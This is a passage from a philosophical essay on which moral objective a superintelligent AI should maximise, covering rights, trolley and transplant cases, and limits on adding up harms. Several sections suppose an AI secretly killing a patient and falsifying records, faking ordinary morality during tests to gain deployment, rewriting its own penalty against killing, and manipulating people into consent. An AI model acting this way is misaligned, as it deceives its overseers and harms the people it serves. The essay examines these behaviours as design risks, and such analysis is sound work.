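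Hendrycks treats the division of credit as only one version of the theory, so he could drop it, but he uses it to stop enormous populations of barely happy AIs from outweighing humanity. Suppose that 1% of a community's pattern is generic information that any newcomer would share. Newcomers divide that 1% among themselves, so their combined weight never exceeds 0.01, however many arrive. If each received full credit for it, a large enough number of them would outweigh the community.

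As Adelstein points out, dividing the credit has the strange result that creating miserable people is good as long as those already here are slightly more miserable. If everyone in the community has a welfare of −10, adding a crowd of people at −9 improves the sum, because the newcomers take over some of the weight.

It also does not reliably prevent replacement. It can stop barely happy AIs from replacing humans, but the super-beneficiaries that Hendrycks fears would be very happy. Suppose the humans have a welfare of 90 and the newcomers have a welfare of 90,000. Once the newcomers greatly outnumber the humans, they contribute about 900 to the sum and the humans about 89. An eigenist planner would then sacrifice all the humans to raise the newcomers' welfare by a tenth. Hendrycks can avoid this by saying that such beings have no connection with us, but then their welfare counts for nothing,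 and it would not matter if somebody tortured them.

Hendrycks's September essay for AI Frontiers repeats the case for Eigenism without answering Adelstein's objections. It presents the theory as a formal version of common sense, in which a parent cares more about their child than about a stranger but still has compassion for both. That is common sense, but it is difficult to say how much more the parent should care, and a designer who wanted to give the theory to a machine would have to put numbers on it.

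### An AI with attachments of its own

Hendrycks wants each AI to build up a long, private history with a particular person, so that losing that person would mean losing part of itself. The AI would then have a reason to protect them that did not depend on human control. He thinks a superintelligence that relates to hundreds of millions of users in the same generic way is a stranger to all of them, and would lose nothing of itself by destroying them.

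This responds to the complaint that a utilitarian AI would have no special ties, because the AI would form ties of its own. But if its weights resembled the human ones in the table, it would care about itself at least six times as much as about its closest companion, and about that companion far more than about all strangers together. In a machine with no rivals, those priorities would be worse than Robbie's loyalty to Harriet, since Robbie at least puts his owner first.

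Hendrycks expects many AIs, each bonded to different people, so an attack on humanity would threaten something many AIs valued. He adds that an AI which abandoned a weaker partner would lose the trust of the others, which might one day be weak themselves. Like Hanson's defence of loyal robots, this argument requires a balance of power between machines. Also, the safety of people without an AI companion would depend on how much other people's machines cared about strangers.

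## Whether such an AI would override individual rights

Someone with no AI companion would need protection that did not depend on an AI's affection. Rights are the usual answer because they protect strangers as much as friends. A welfare maximiser would give rights some weight, since people suffer when others violate their rights and worry when they expect it, but in Ben's case that weight was too small to protect his bone marrow.

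### Constraints and goals

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treated rights as constraints, meaning limits on what anyone may do to a person. He contrasted this with a "utilitarianism of rights", whose goal is to minimise violations. The two views differ when one violation would prevent several. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, W is about to kill X, Y and Z, and A can stop him only by killing B, who has done nothing. An agent that aimed to minimise killings would kill B. Nozick thought A must not, because B is a separate person with only one life, and A would be using him for the benefit of others.

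A machine that kept the peace by minimising killings could do terrible things. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagines a judge facing rioters who will kill five hostages unless he finds the person guilty of a certain crime. He does not know who did it, but he can save the five by framing an innocent man and having him executed. The machine would frame the man because that would result in one killing instead of five.

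Foot also discusses the worry that, without some limit of this kind, bad people could control good ones. A murderer who always kept his word could make it your duty to kill one person by threatening to kill two. A clever maximiser might ignore all such threats to discourage people from making them, but this would work only if blackmailers knew about the policy and believed it.

Critics find constraints paradoxical because, if killing is so terrible, it seems odd to forbid a killing that would prevent five others. *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) starts from a case in which five people are each about to murder someone and a protagonist can stop them by killing a sixth person. A kind onlooker who cared equally about all six potential victims would presumably hope that the protagonist does it. The usual answer is that each of us has a special duty not to kill, much as each parent has a special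 duty to their own child, and that neither duty determines what onlookers should hope for.

This answer is awkward for a designer, who decides in advance how an AI will behave but does not act himself. If constraints exist only to keep each agent from doing wrong himself, a designer might still prefer a machine that kills one person to prevent five killings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) notes that many people find this concern with one's own conduct narcissistic. It also describes theories based on the victim's right not to have his body, labour or talents used without his consent. On that view, a designer who builds a machine to use people without their consent has helped to wrong them.

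### The surgeon's five patients

Foot compared two cases in which a hospital can save several people only if one other person dies. In the first, a patient needs the hospital's whole supply of a drug to survive, but five others arrive who need only a fifth of it each. Most of us would give it to the five. In the second, the hospital can save several patients only by killing someone and making a serum from his body. Most of us would refuse, though the numbers may be the same. Foot explained this by saying that we have a stronger duty not to injure people than to help them. With the drug, the hospital is only choosing whom to help, but making the serum would mean injuring one person to help others.

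The best-known version comes from Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*. A surgeon has five patients who will die today without organ transplants. A healthy young man whose organs would save all five comes in for a check-up. The surgeon asks for his organs, and he sympathises but refuses. Cutting him up anyway would save a net four lives, but everyone Thomson asked said that the surgeon may not do so.

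Utilitarians reply that we are favouring the young man only because he happens to be healthy. If the six did not know which of them had the good organs, they would all choose the operation, which would raise each person's chance of survival from one in six to five in six. This is a good argument for a scheme that people could join in advance, but a weaker one for operating on someone who never joined and has just refused.

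Philosophers disagree about why the operation is wrong. The reason can't simply be that killing one person is worse than letting five die. Thomson describes a bystander who sees a runaway trolley heading for five workmen and can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. She thinks he is permitted to turn it, even though turning it would kill one person and doing nothing would only let five die.

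Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means seems to fit both cases. In *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment*, Mougan and Brand (2023) use it to argue for measures of fairness in AI that do not trade one person's dignity for other people's benefit. Thomson suggests testing whether an agent is using someone by asking if the plan would still work had that person vanished beforehand. The surgeon's plan would fail, while the bystander's would still succeed.

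The test is clear, which makes it appealing to anyone who wants to program it, but Thomson rejects it. If the side track looped back towards the five, the trolley would reach them unless the one man's body stopped it, so the bystander would need him there. She doubts that an extra piece of track could make such a moral difference. The test is also too lenient in one of Foot's cases, where a hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but the process will send lethal fumes into the room of a sixth who can't be moved. The plan would work just as well if he vanished, yet Thomson is sure that the hospital must not go ahead.

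Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, compared rights to trumps in a card game. An act that infringes someone's right needs a better justification than that it would do the most good overall. Thomson agrees, but thinks the bystander has such a justification, because he shifts a danger that already threatens five people onto one, and turning a trolley does not in itself infringe anyone's rights. Pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley would be different, because pushing him infringes his rights even if he comes to no harm. She admits that she doesn't know why redirecting dangers should be an exception.

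All these views forbid the surgeon's operation, so a designer could adopt that verdict without deciding between them. The disputed cases would matter more in practice, because an AI that ran factories and power stations would rarely face a choice like the surgeon's but would constantly face choices like the one about the gas.

### Mill's justice and rule utilitarianism

John Stuart Mill devoted the last chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861) to justice, which he thought had always been one of the strongest obstacles to accepting the theory. In his view, to have a right is to have something that society ought to protect for you, and the only reason he could give for this protection was general utility. He thought this reason was unusually strong because rights protect our security, without which we could enjoy nothing else for more than a moment. He therefore held that the rules of justice bind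 us more strictly than other moral rules.

They still have exceptions. Mill wrote that it may be a duty to steal food or medicine to save a life, or to kidnap the only qualified doctor and force him to work. Many people who oppose the surgeon's operation would agree about the medicine. But Mill's reasoning could also justify taking Ben's marrow if Chloe's life depended on it, since that might be no worse for him than being kidnapped.

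Rule utilitarians hold that an act is right if it follows the rules that would do the most good if people generally accepted them. "Surgeons may kill patients for their organs" would be a disastrous rule, so the surgeon must not operate even if this particular killing would do good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics think this view has to take one of three forms. If we follow the rule even when breaking it would do more good, we seem to be worshipping rules. If we add an exception for every such case, we are back to judging each act by its results. If we teach the public the strict rule and keep the exceptions to ourselves, our morality depends on secrecy.

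Hare's case for simple rules is reasonable for humans, but a superintelligence could learn and apply a rule with a thousand exceptions. Its ideal rule might be to kill only when it is almost certain that killing will do more good, and that rule would not reassure the young man. However, a rule utilitarian can count the interests of everyone who has to live with the AI, and they might do better with a simple rule they could understand and check.

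### Error, fear and precedent

Like Hare, many utilitarians think that such cases hardly ever arise outside philosophers' examples. The surgeon might have misjudged the patients' chances. Other people might find out and become afraid of hospitals, or his colleagues might follow his example with less skill. *What a way to go*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that killing one person to save five is right in a sufficiently contrived case, but it defends laws and norms that stop doctors from thinking this way, because the results in real life would be bad.

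The strength of this defence depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose the operation would certainly save all five, for a net gain of four lives, but the loss of trust if it were discovered would be as bad as losing 1,000 lives. At a 1% chance of discovery, the expected loss is 10 lives, so killing the young man results in a net expected loss of 6 lives. At a 0.01% chance, the expected loss is 0.1 lives, so killing him results in a net expected gain of 3.9 lives. The two options are equal at 0.4%.

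We can include surgical error as well. If s is the chance that the operation saves all five (otherwise it saves nobody) and q is the chance of discovery, the expected gain in lives is

5s − 1 − 1,000q

A human surgeon with an 80% chance of success and a 1% chance of discovery has an expected gain of −7. He should also doubt his own figures, since most people who conclude that a murder would be for the best are wrong. A superintelligence with a 99% chance of success and a 0.01% chance of discovery has an expected gain of 3.85. It might choose a patient with no family, make the death look natural and alter the hospital's records.

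One could object that a single AI would run thousands of hospitals, so the discovery of one killing would destroy trust in all of them. If that led to a million deaths, the operation would be worthwhile only if the chance of discovery were below 0.0004%. But this just means that the AI has to hide the killing more reliably. The practical defence therefore weakens both as an agent makes fewer mistakes and as it gets better at hiding its acts.

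The risk of setting a bad example is also different for a machine. A surgeon who considers killing a patient may worry that a worse surgeon will imitate him, but that can't happen if the killing stays secret. Copies of the AI would not need an example, because they would all make the same calculation.

### Secret morality

Sidgwick believed that truthfulness and keeping promises generally make people happier, but he had to say when utilitarians may make exceptions. He concluded that the same act could be right if it stayed secret and wrong if people were going to hear about it. He added that utilitarians should keep this opinion fairly secret too, because it would do harm if it spread.

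Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. Such a governor rules for the good of the population by principles he does not disclose to them. In *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, Cholbi describes the worry more exactly, calling a moral theory esoteric if its own truth would give some people sufficient reason not to believe it or rely on it in making decisions.

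In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick by arguing that if consequences determine what is right, it must sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly or to recommend in public. Brad Hooker's reply, *Publicity in morality*, notes that they also accept strong consequentialist reasons for openness in most circumstances.

Their logic seems sound, because whether a theory is true is a separate question from whether advertising it does good. But the defence gives designers another reason for alarm. Openness is usually best among people because secrets leak and liars lose their reputations, and a superintelligence might be able to prevent both. It could pretend to follow ordinary morality even in tests, sparing everyone in a simulated hospital so that its designers would put it in charge of a real one.

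### Better options and public fear

A utilitarian can reply that a superintelligence would hardly ever need to kill anyone. It could grow organs, invent a treatment or find a willing donor. *Counterintuitive intuitions*, an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, suggests an option that most people overlook even in the standard case: the five patients could agree to draw lots and use the loser's organs to save the others. In Thomson's version they would not need lots, because the patient with the failing heart has the two lungs and two kidneys that the other four need. If he agreed to give them up, five of the six would live, as many as if the surgeon killed the young man.

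This reply makes the conflict rarer, but a maximiser would choose the harmless option only if it also did the most good. Suppose the AI could grow new organs and save all six people in the hospital, but the same equipment could instead save two patients elsewhere. If it grows the organs, six of the eight survive. If it kills the young man for his organs and sends the equipment to the other two, seven survive, so a maximiser would kill him even though it had a harmless option.

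Another reply is that if people knew the AI running their hospitals would kill them whenever doing so would raise total welfare, they would be afraid even before it had killed anyone. That fear would lower welfare, so the AI would have a reason to make itself trustworthy, perhaps by accepting a ban on killing that it could not remove. A utilitarian designer would have a similar reason to give the AI a different goal.

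The argument works only if people can check what the AI does. If they can't tell whether it is killing patients, they will be equally afraid either way, so their fear gives the AI no reason to spare the young man.

### Writing rights into the objective

A designer could put rights directly into the machine's goal. Roff suggests looking to constraints to avoid the harms of simple maximising. The obvious method is to subtract points for violations. Taking Ben's marrow scored 19 and leaving him alone scored 17, so a 3-point penalty for using force would protect him. But it would no longer protect him if the transplant raised Chloe's welfare by just over one more point.

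It matters a great deal which violations the penalty covers. Suppose an AI loses one point for every death, plus a penalty for certain killings. In each of the cases below, it can kill one innocent person to save others. In the third, the AI is like a surgeon in another of Thomson's examples, who carelessly gave his five patients a chemical that destroyed their organs. If they die, he will have killed them, but Thomson still thinks he must not cut up the young man to save them.

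| Extra penalty | Save five patients | Stop others murdering five | Save five it has poisoned | Save a million patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Kills | Kills | Kills | Kills |
| 100 for each killing by anyone | Refuses | Kills | Kills | Kills |
| 100 for each killing by the AI | Refuses | Refuses | Kills | Kills |
| Infinite for each killing by the AI | Refuses | Refuses | No answer | Refuses |
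| 100 for each killing by the AI through what it does now | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Kills |

A penalty on everybody's killings produces the utilitarianism of rights that Nozick rejected. Limiting the penalty to the AI's own killings protects the young man from being sacrificed to stop other people's murders, but not from being sacrificed to reduce the AI's own penalty. If the AI has poisoned five people and can save them by operating on him, it loses 101 points by operating and 505 by letting them die.

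An infinite penalty for killing resembles an absolute right, but it fails when an action only risks killing someone. Suppose an ambulance that will save a patient has a one-in-a-million chance of running over a pedestrian. A millionth of an infinite loss is still infinite, so the AI doesn't send the ambulance. If every option carries some risk of killing someone, all the options score as infinitely bad and the AI has no basis for choosing between them. It has the same problem with the poisoned patients, because killing one person and killing five get the same infinite penalty. The designer could have the AI ignore risks below 1%, but if it then took a thousand separate 0.9% risks of killing someone, it would kill nine people on average.

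The ban could instead cover only intended killings, which would let the ambulance leave the garage. Foot compares a tram driver who steers towards one man to avoid five with a judge who frames an innocent man. If the man on the track survives by clinging to the tunnel wall, the driver does not finish him off with a crowbar, whereas the judge has to make sure that the innocent man dies. But the surgeon could say that he intends only to take the young man's organs, and would be delighted if the young man somehow survived. Foot mocks a similar excuse, in which trapped cave explorers blow up a man who is blocking the exit and claim that they only wanted to blast him into small pieces. She also points out that it is hard to say which effects are too close to the plan to count as unintended.

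The AI could also be made to compensate people. Nozick allowed that one may sometimes cross a person's boundaries without consent if one fully compensates them for the loss. Suppose the agent takes Ben's marrow and then moves 2 points of welfare from Chloe to him. Ana has 5, Ben has 5 and Chloe has 9, so the total is still 19 and nobody is worse off than if the agent had given Chloe the drug alone. Ben has lost no welfare, but the agent has ignored his refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Nozick points out that elsewhere in the book he objected to such systems because they allow people to use one another as means so long as they provide compensation.

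### Rankings for each agent and time

The last row of the table uses a method that philosophers call consequentialising. Baumann explains in *Going Algorithmic* that James Dreier gave a simple recipe for it in 1993. We take whatever matters in a moral theory and include it in the consequences. For example, if the theory forbids breaking promises, we say that a world is worse because someone has broken a promise in it.

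This is not enough if everyone shares one ranking of outcomes. Suppose Pat could break one promise so that Rob can keep two. If all promises have the same value, Pat should break hers. We could say that Pat's promise is worth more than both of Rob's, but then Rob would have to break his promises whenever this allowed Pat to keep hers. Most people who believe in promises think that each person should keep their own. The solution is to give Pat and Rob different rankings, so that the outcome in which Pat keeps her promise is better relative to Pat, and the one in which Rob keeps his is better relative to Rob. The rankings must also differ between times, to stop Pat from breaking a promise today so that she can keep two tomorrow.

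Some philosophers doubt that outcomes can be good "relative to" someone in this sense, or that the method works for every moral theory. But the method is practical for a designer because the AI can still maximise something. It gives the ordinary verdict in the first three cases in the table, and it can handle small risks.

It also creates loopholes, which a superintelligence would be good at finding. If the AI persuades a human surgeon to kill the young man, it has not killed anyone itself, and on its own ranking the result is one ordinary death instead of five. It therefore has a reason to persuade the surgeon. It could also let the young man fall ill and withhold treatment until he died and his organs were available. Foot considers a version of this in which people decide not to feed a beggar because they need bodies for medical research, and thinks we would regard this as an injury and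 not just a failure to help. A designer could add penalties for persuading others to kill and for letting people die in order to use them. If the designer also made an exception for people who consent, the AI would have a reason to manipulate people into consenting.

If the AI's ranking changes over time, the AI might remove its own penalty for killing. Today it gives special weight only to what it does today. If it expects to face the surgeon's choice tomorrow, it counts tomorrow's killing as one death that would prevent five. It would then prefer its future self to operate, and might remove the penalty overnight. To prevent this, the designer would have to make the AI count rewriting itself, or building another machine without the penalty, as a violation today.

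The AI's copies would not share a goal either. If one killing could save a million people, each copy would be willing to do it but would prefer another copy to do it, because its own ranking would then count the killing as only an ordinary death. People face the same awkwardness when somebody has to do an unpleasant job, but in a system that depends on thousands of copies working together, it could cause serious conflicts.

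### When the stakes are astronomical

The AI with a penalty of 100 points refuses to kill one person to save five but would do it to save a million, and many people would agree with it. Rawling, in *Deontology*, calls a rule that holds only up to a point a threshold constraint, and philosophers call the general view threshold deontology. The threshold may be the same for every wrong or lower for lesser wrongs, so that saving a few lives might justify stealing a car but not torturing someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument that the version with varying thresholds gives the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism in which an agent's own acts get extra weight, which is roughly what a finite penalty provides.

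Any particular threshold is hard to justify. If torturing an innocent person to save 1,000 lives is acceptable, it is hard to see why doing so to save 900 would be wrong. A threshold can also create bad incentives. Suppose that 999 people are in danger and the threshold is 1,000. An agent could put one more person in danger, which would make it permissible to kill an innocent person to save them all. This problem rarely arises among humans, who seldom control how many people are at risk, but a superintelligence might often have that control.

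The larger difficulty is that almost everything a superintelligence does could affect the whole future. Suppose the threshold for overriding a right is a million lives, and the AI thinks the future could contain 10²⁴ good lives if things go well. An act that raises the probability of that future by 1 in 10¹⁸ is then worth a million lives in expectation. Killing a journalist who might slow down a space programme could easily meet the threshold. An AI that calculated this way would respect rights only when it thought violating them would make almost no difference to the distant future.

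A designer could exclude people who do not exist yet from the AI's calculations. This would reduce the stakes considerably, but eight billion people are alive now, so an act that lowered the risk of human extinction by 0.0125 percentage points would still save a million lives in expectation. Excluding future people would also mean that no threat to them could justify violating someone's rights.

Requiring the AI to be fairly sure of the benefit is more promising. It could then kill one person only if doing so was, say, more likely than not to save a million others, so a tiny probability of benefit would not justify killing the journalist. But the AI could get around the rule by grouping its acts, because a plan that included a thousand killings might be more likely than not to save a million lives even if no single killing was. The rule therefore has to apply to each victim separately. People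 would also have to trust the AI's estimate when that estimate would permit it to kill.

The remaining option is to set no threshold at which rights give way. Kant endorsed the saying that we should do justice though the world perish. Nozick left open whether rights may yield to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror". An absolute ban on killing the innocent seems fanatical if the only alternative is a million deaths, and few of us would want a human leader to always follow it.

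The case for an absolute ban on violating rights is stronger for a superintelligence, because people could not check its claim that a catastrophe was coming. The utilitarian reply that the AI would have better options also supports the ban. If it can nearly always find a way to help people without violating anyone's rights, the ban will rarely stop it from saving many lives.

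## Whether harms and benefits to different people can be added up

An AI that never violated anyone's rights would still have to decide whom to help. Suppose it could either cure one person of a fatal disease or spare a million people a headache. A utilitarian would help the million if their total gain is larger. Many philosophers think the total is irrelevant here, because no single person would receive all those small benefits.

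### The separateness of persons

John Rawls made this complaint famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Sidgwick had compared the good of everyone to the good of a single life. Rawls objected that this treats the members of a society as if they were parts of one person, and concluded that utilitarianism does not take the distinction between persons seriously.

Almost any policy imposes losses on some people for the sake of others. So does Rawls's own theory, which requires making the worst position in society as good as possible. To count against utilitarianism in particular, the complaint has to be about adding the losses and gains together.

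The philosopher Christine Korsgaard objects to adding up harms and benefits to different people because she thinks that everything good is good for somebody. Mougan and Brand quote her conclusion that what is good for me plus what is good for you need not be good for anyone. If Adam would enjoy a gift more than Eve would, giving it to him is better for him and worse for her, and there is no third party for whom it is better on the whole.

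A utilitarian could reply that a total can matter even if it doesn't belong to any one person. A crowd's combined weight can snap a lift's cable, though no one in the crowd weighs that much. Korsgaard could answer that no one bears all of a crowd's suffering the way the cable bears all of the crowd's weight.

Derek Parfit thought that only psychological links, such as memories and intentions, hold a single life together. If so, the boundaries between lives may matter less than Rawls supposed. Steuwer argues in *One by one moral theory* that the separateness of persons still matters even if it doesn't matter whether we persist as the same person. Parfit's view could also count against utilitarianism, because if I am only loosely connected to the person I will be in thirty years, then perhaps even adding up harms and benefits within one life needs a defence.

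### Whether five deaths are worse than one

In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), the American philosopher John Taurek discussed Foot's case of a scarce drug that can save either one patient who needs all of it or five others. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin.

Taurek denied that five deaths are worse than one. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* quotes him refusing to call them worse without explaining "to whom or for whom or relative to what purpose". Saving five people instead of a sixth, David, is better for each of the five and worse for David, but no one person loses five lives. A follower of Taurek would still save all six rather than only the five, since that is better for David and worse for nobody.

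The coin gives everyone a 50% chance. Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, follows the philosopher Weyma Lübbe in treating this as the highest equal chance all six can have. Flipping the coin saves three people on average, whereas the ordinary rule always saves five. A lottery that gave David one chance in six and the group the other five would save 4.3 on average. The coin is harder to accept with larger numbers. If a million people needed what David needs, flipping it would leave about half a million of them to die on average.

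Moreno replies that people who refuse to add up lives often have another reason to save the greater number. Like the six people in the surgeon's case, these six might have agreed to save the five before anyone knew who would need the whole supply. Each of them would then have had a five-in-six chance of survival, compared with one in two if a coin toss decided. But if David had known from birth that he would need a large dose, he would have had no reason to agree. Moreno adds that people alive now cannot make such an agreement with future generations, because they already know which group they are in.

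Some institutions decline to save as many people as possible. According to Moreno, the organ-sharing network Eurotransplant gives patients who need several organs the same chance as patients who need one.

Taurek also argued from what people may do for themselves. Suppose that Chloe will die unless Ben loses an arm. Most of us think that Ben may keep his arm. Taurek inferred that a bystander may also choose to save Ben's arm rather than Chloe's life. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies that we have to give up one of three claims: that we ought to save the life rather than the arm, that Ben may save his own arm, or that a bystander may do whatever Ben may do. Godwin and stricter utilitarians would say that Ben must give up the arm. Most other people would reject the claim about the bystander, and they seem right to. Ben may favour himself because the arm is his, and a hospital could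 not use that reason to justify saving the arm and letting Chloe die.

### Comparing claims one by one

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a method that avoids adding up harms and benefits to different people. He argued that we should follow rules that nobody could reasonably reject, and that only individuals can reject a rule, so different people's objections cannot be combined into a stronger one. To choose between two options, we find the strongest objection that any one person has to each, and pick the option whose strongest objection is weaker.

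In Scanlon's best-known case, equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, and electric shocks are causing him extreme pain. Rescuers can free him only by switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match with an hour left to play. If a billion people are watching, they will miss a total of 250 million hours of football. Scanlon thinks we should free Jones at once, however many are watching, because his objection to an hour of agony is much stronger than any one viewer's objection to missing fifteen minutes of football.

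If we compare only gains and losses of welfare, this method does not protect Ben's bone marrow. Ben loses 2 points if it is taken and Chloe gains 4, so Chloe has the stronger claim, and the utilitarian sum also favors taking it. Scanlon lets people object for other reasons, such as having a special say over their own bodies, but then that reason protects Ben, not the comparison of welfare. This method and the utilitarian sum disagree when many people gain a little each. If the agent's breaking its promise to Ana took 3 points from her and gave 100 strangers 0.1 points each, the total would rise by 7, but Ana would still have the strongest claim.

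Tomlin (2017) points out in *On Limited Aggregation* that someone can add up benefits to different people when deciding whom to save and still hold that we may not kill one person to provide those benefits.

The one-by-one method has trouble with equal claims. If we can save either one stranger or two, the strongest objection is the same on both sides. Scanlon would save the two, because otherwise the second of them could complain that her life had made no difference to the decision. Critics such as the philosopher Michael Otsuka reply that her complaint has force only when combined with the other person's, so Scanlon is adding up lives after all.

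The method has a worse problem when claims are slightly unequal. Followed strictly, it would require saving one person from death rather than a billion from paralysis. Tomlin finds this less plausible than any of the alternatives.

### From one death to ten billion headaches

In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) defends the view that preventing enough mild headaches could justify killing an innocent person. He reasons that one death seems less bad than a million broken legs, which seem less bad than ten billion mild headaches. If "better than" is transitive, then one death is less bad than ten billion mild headaches. Anyone who finds these steps too large can add intermediate harms, such as mutilations, broken ankles and sprained ankles.

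One way to resist the argument is to deny one of the steps in its chain. *Headaches, Lives and Value*, which replies to Norcross, argues from the nature of human well-being that no number of headaches can outweigh the loss of a good life. But if the chain has enough small steps, denying one means that some harm is worse than any number of only slightly milder harms. For example, if the denied step is the one between death and severe mutilation, one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe.

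The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts the steps but rejects transitivity, using a chain that Stuart Rachels devised. It begins with a very long life that includes two years of excruciating torture. Four years of slightly milder pain would be worse, eight years of pain slightly milder than that would be worse again, and so on down to millions of years with a mildly annoying hangnail. But Temkin thinks the hangnail is better than the torture. One person suffers all this pain, so the puzzle arises even without adding up harms to different people.

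To explain why torture is worse, Temkin suggests that two years of it might score 7 for badness, while a hangnail can never score more than 1, however long it lasts. Norcross points out that these scores contradict the claim that each life in the chain is worse than the one before. If that claim is true, the scores must rise from 7 at each step, so the last life cannot score 1 or less.

Giving up transitivity can also leave someone with no best option. In Norcross's example, a trolley driver must choose between killing one person, breaking a million legs, and causing ten billion headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death, then every option is worse than one of the others. Norcross's conclusion avoids this problem. It is hard to believe, but our reactions to ten billion headaches may be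 a poor guide, since nobody can imagine so many.

### Lives for convenience

Norcross adds that most of us already accept some deaths for the sake of small comforts. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives every year but cause some inconvenience. Few people think the government has a duty to impose one, and anyone who does must explain why the limit should not be 40 or 30.

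Norcross doubts it matters that we cannot name the people who die because of higher speed limits. Suppose a series of accidents has killed almost everyone in New York, and the governor orders soldiers to find the few survivors, write down their names and kill them. Killing the survivors with a hydrogen bomb, without finding out who they were, would be no better.

A more important difference is that drivers both face the danger and enjoy the convenience. Each driver can prefer faster roads for her own benefit, so we don't need to add up different people's gains. This argument does less to justify the danger to children and to pedestrians who never drive.

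### Limited aggregation

Many people want to add up some claims and ignore others. Scanlon himself suggested that a lesser harm should count if it is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) develops this into a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. A person's claim to help is stronger the more she would gain from it and the worse off she would be without it. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. Under this principle, we should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

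In *Why sore throats don't aggregate against a life, but arms do*, Voorhoeve decides which claims are close enough by asking what each person may do for herself. Someone who could save either her own arm or a stranger's life may save her arm, so enough lost arms can outweigh a death. But she must put up with a sore throat to save a life. Each person with a sore throat therefore has to agree, from her own point of view, that the dying person comes first, however many sore throats there are. Taurek also started from a person's freedom to save his own arm, but Voorhoeve draws a weaker and more plausible conclusion from it, since on his view a single arm never outweighs a life.

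The philosopher Frances Kamm, whose work inspired this account, sometimes sets a higher threshold for which harms can add up to outweigh a death. In one book she denies that even 10,000 cases of paraplegia could do so. Voorhoeve calls that view absurd as a guide for a health service. The justification just given doesn't support it either, because a person is permitted to save herself from paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life.

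Tomlin tests limited aggregation with three kinds of claim. In the example, ten severe impairments outweigh one death, and ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment, but a mild impairment is too slight to count against a death.

| Whom we can save | Whom limited aggregation saves |
|---|---|
| One from death, or ten from severe impairment | The ten |
| Ten from severe impairment, or 100 from mild impairment | The 100 |
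| 100 from mild impairment, or one from death | The one |
| Any one of these three groups | The ten |

The first three choices run in a circle. The last is odd because we would save the 100 if we had only the two impaired groups to choose from, but we save the ten when a dying person also needs help, even though we do not save that person. Voorhoeve and Kamm reply that it would be disrespectful to let someone die to spare others mild impairments, but not to spare them severe ones. Tomlin accepts this reply and notes that a utilitarian's choices can also run in a circle, for instance when one job candidate would be miserable only if a particular rival got the job.

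Groups that contain claims of different strengths cause more trouble, because the principle does not specify which claim sets the standard. Suppose the strongest claim in either group sets it. A lifeboat crew is heading for 100 people who face mild impairment, leaving behind ten who face severe impairment. Then the crew learns that one of the 100 is dying. The mild impairments no longer count, because they are too minor compared with a death, and the ten severe impairments outweigh the one death. The crew therefore has to turn around and save the ten, even though the 100 are in more danger than it had thought.

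Suppose instead that the standard is the strongest claim in the opposing group, and that ten severe impairments only just outweigh one death. One person with a mild impairment now joins the dying person, and a billion people with mild impairments join the ten. The single newcomer's claim counts because it is compared with severe impairments, while the billion mild claims are compared with a death and so don't count. His claim can be enough to make us save two people and abandon a billion and ten. Tomlin accepted limited aggregation until he found these cases, and he suspects that no rule for setting the standard can avoid both kinds of result.

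Suppose a hospital has a budget of $1 million, which would pay for two life-saving operations at $500,000 each or a billion headache pills at a tenth of a cent each. It could also pay for one operation and half a billion pills, so no two patients strictly compete. Voorhoeve's principle therefore does not apply as it stands, because it covers only claims that we cannot satisfy together. The obvious extension is to ignore any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim anyone has. But suppose the hospital can save its one dying patient very cheaply. Under the extension, it would have to spend the rest on a few expensive treatments for severe impairment rather than a great many cheap ones for mild impairment, because mild impairment gives too weak a claim compared with the dying patient's, even though the hospital has already saved that patient.

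### Horton's dilemma

Joe Horton argues in "Always Aggregate" (2018) that every version of limited aggregation faces one of two bad results. Hart restates them in "Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma" (2024) with an example of hospital wards, in which four lost limbs balance one death and four lost fingers balance one case of paraplegia, but lost fingers do not count against a death.

Suppose we can help only one of two wards. Ward A has one dying man, and Ward B has 1,000 people who will each lose a finger. We save Ward A. Then 100 people who face paraplegia join Ward A, and five people who will each lose a limb join Ward B. Some versions of limited aggregation now switch to Ward B, because the five limbs outweigh the death and the 1,000 fingers outweigh the paraplegia. The additions make Ward A lose even though it gained more people than Ward B, with stronger claims. Hart agrees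 that any theory with this result is untenable.

To avoid this, a theory must still imply that we should save Ward A. But if we made the choices separately, we would save the five limbs rather than the dying man, and the 1,000 fingers rather than the 100 people facing paraplegia. So we would save the limbs and the fingers when the choices are separate, but not when they are combined. Hart shows that no version of limited aggregation can escape this second result, and argues that it is acceptable. The presence of a dying man changes whether lost fingers count, just as eleven footballers may each be better than their opposite numbers and still make a worse team.

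Under Hart's own rule, we match each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side. The paraplegia cancels the lost limbs, which leaves nothing that can outweigh the death, so we save Ward A.

Horton has an example against this kind of answer. One pair of buttons on your left lets you save either the dying man or the five limbs, and another pair on your right lets you save either the 100 people facing paraplegia or the 1,000 fingers. If your arms are too short to reach both pairs at once, you should apparently save the limbs and then the fingers, but if they are slightly longer, you may save the man and the 100 people.

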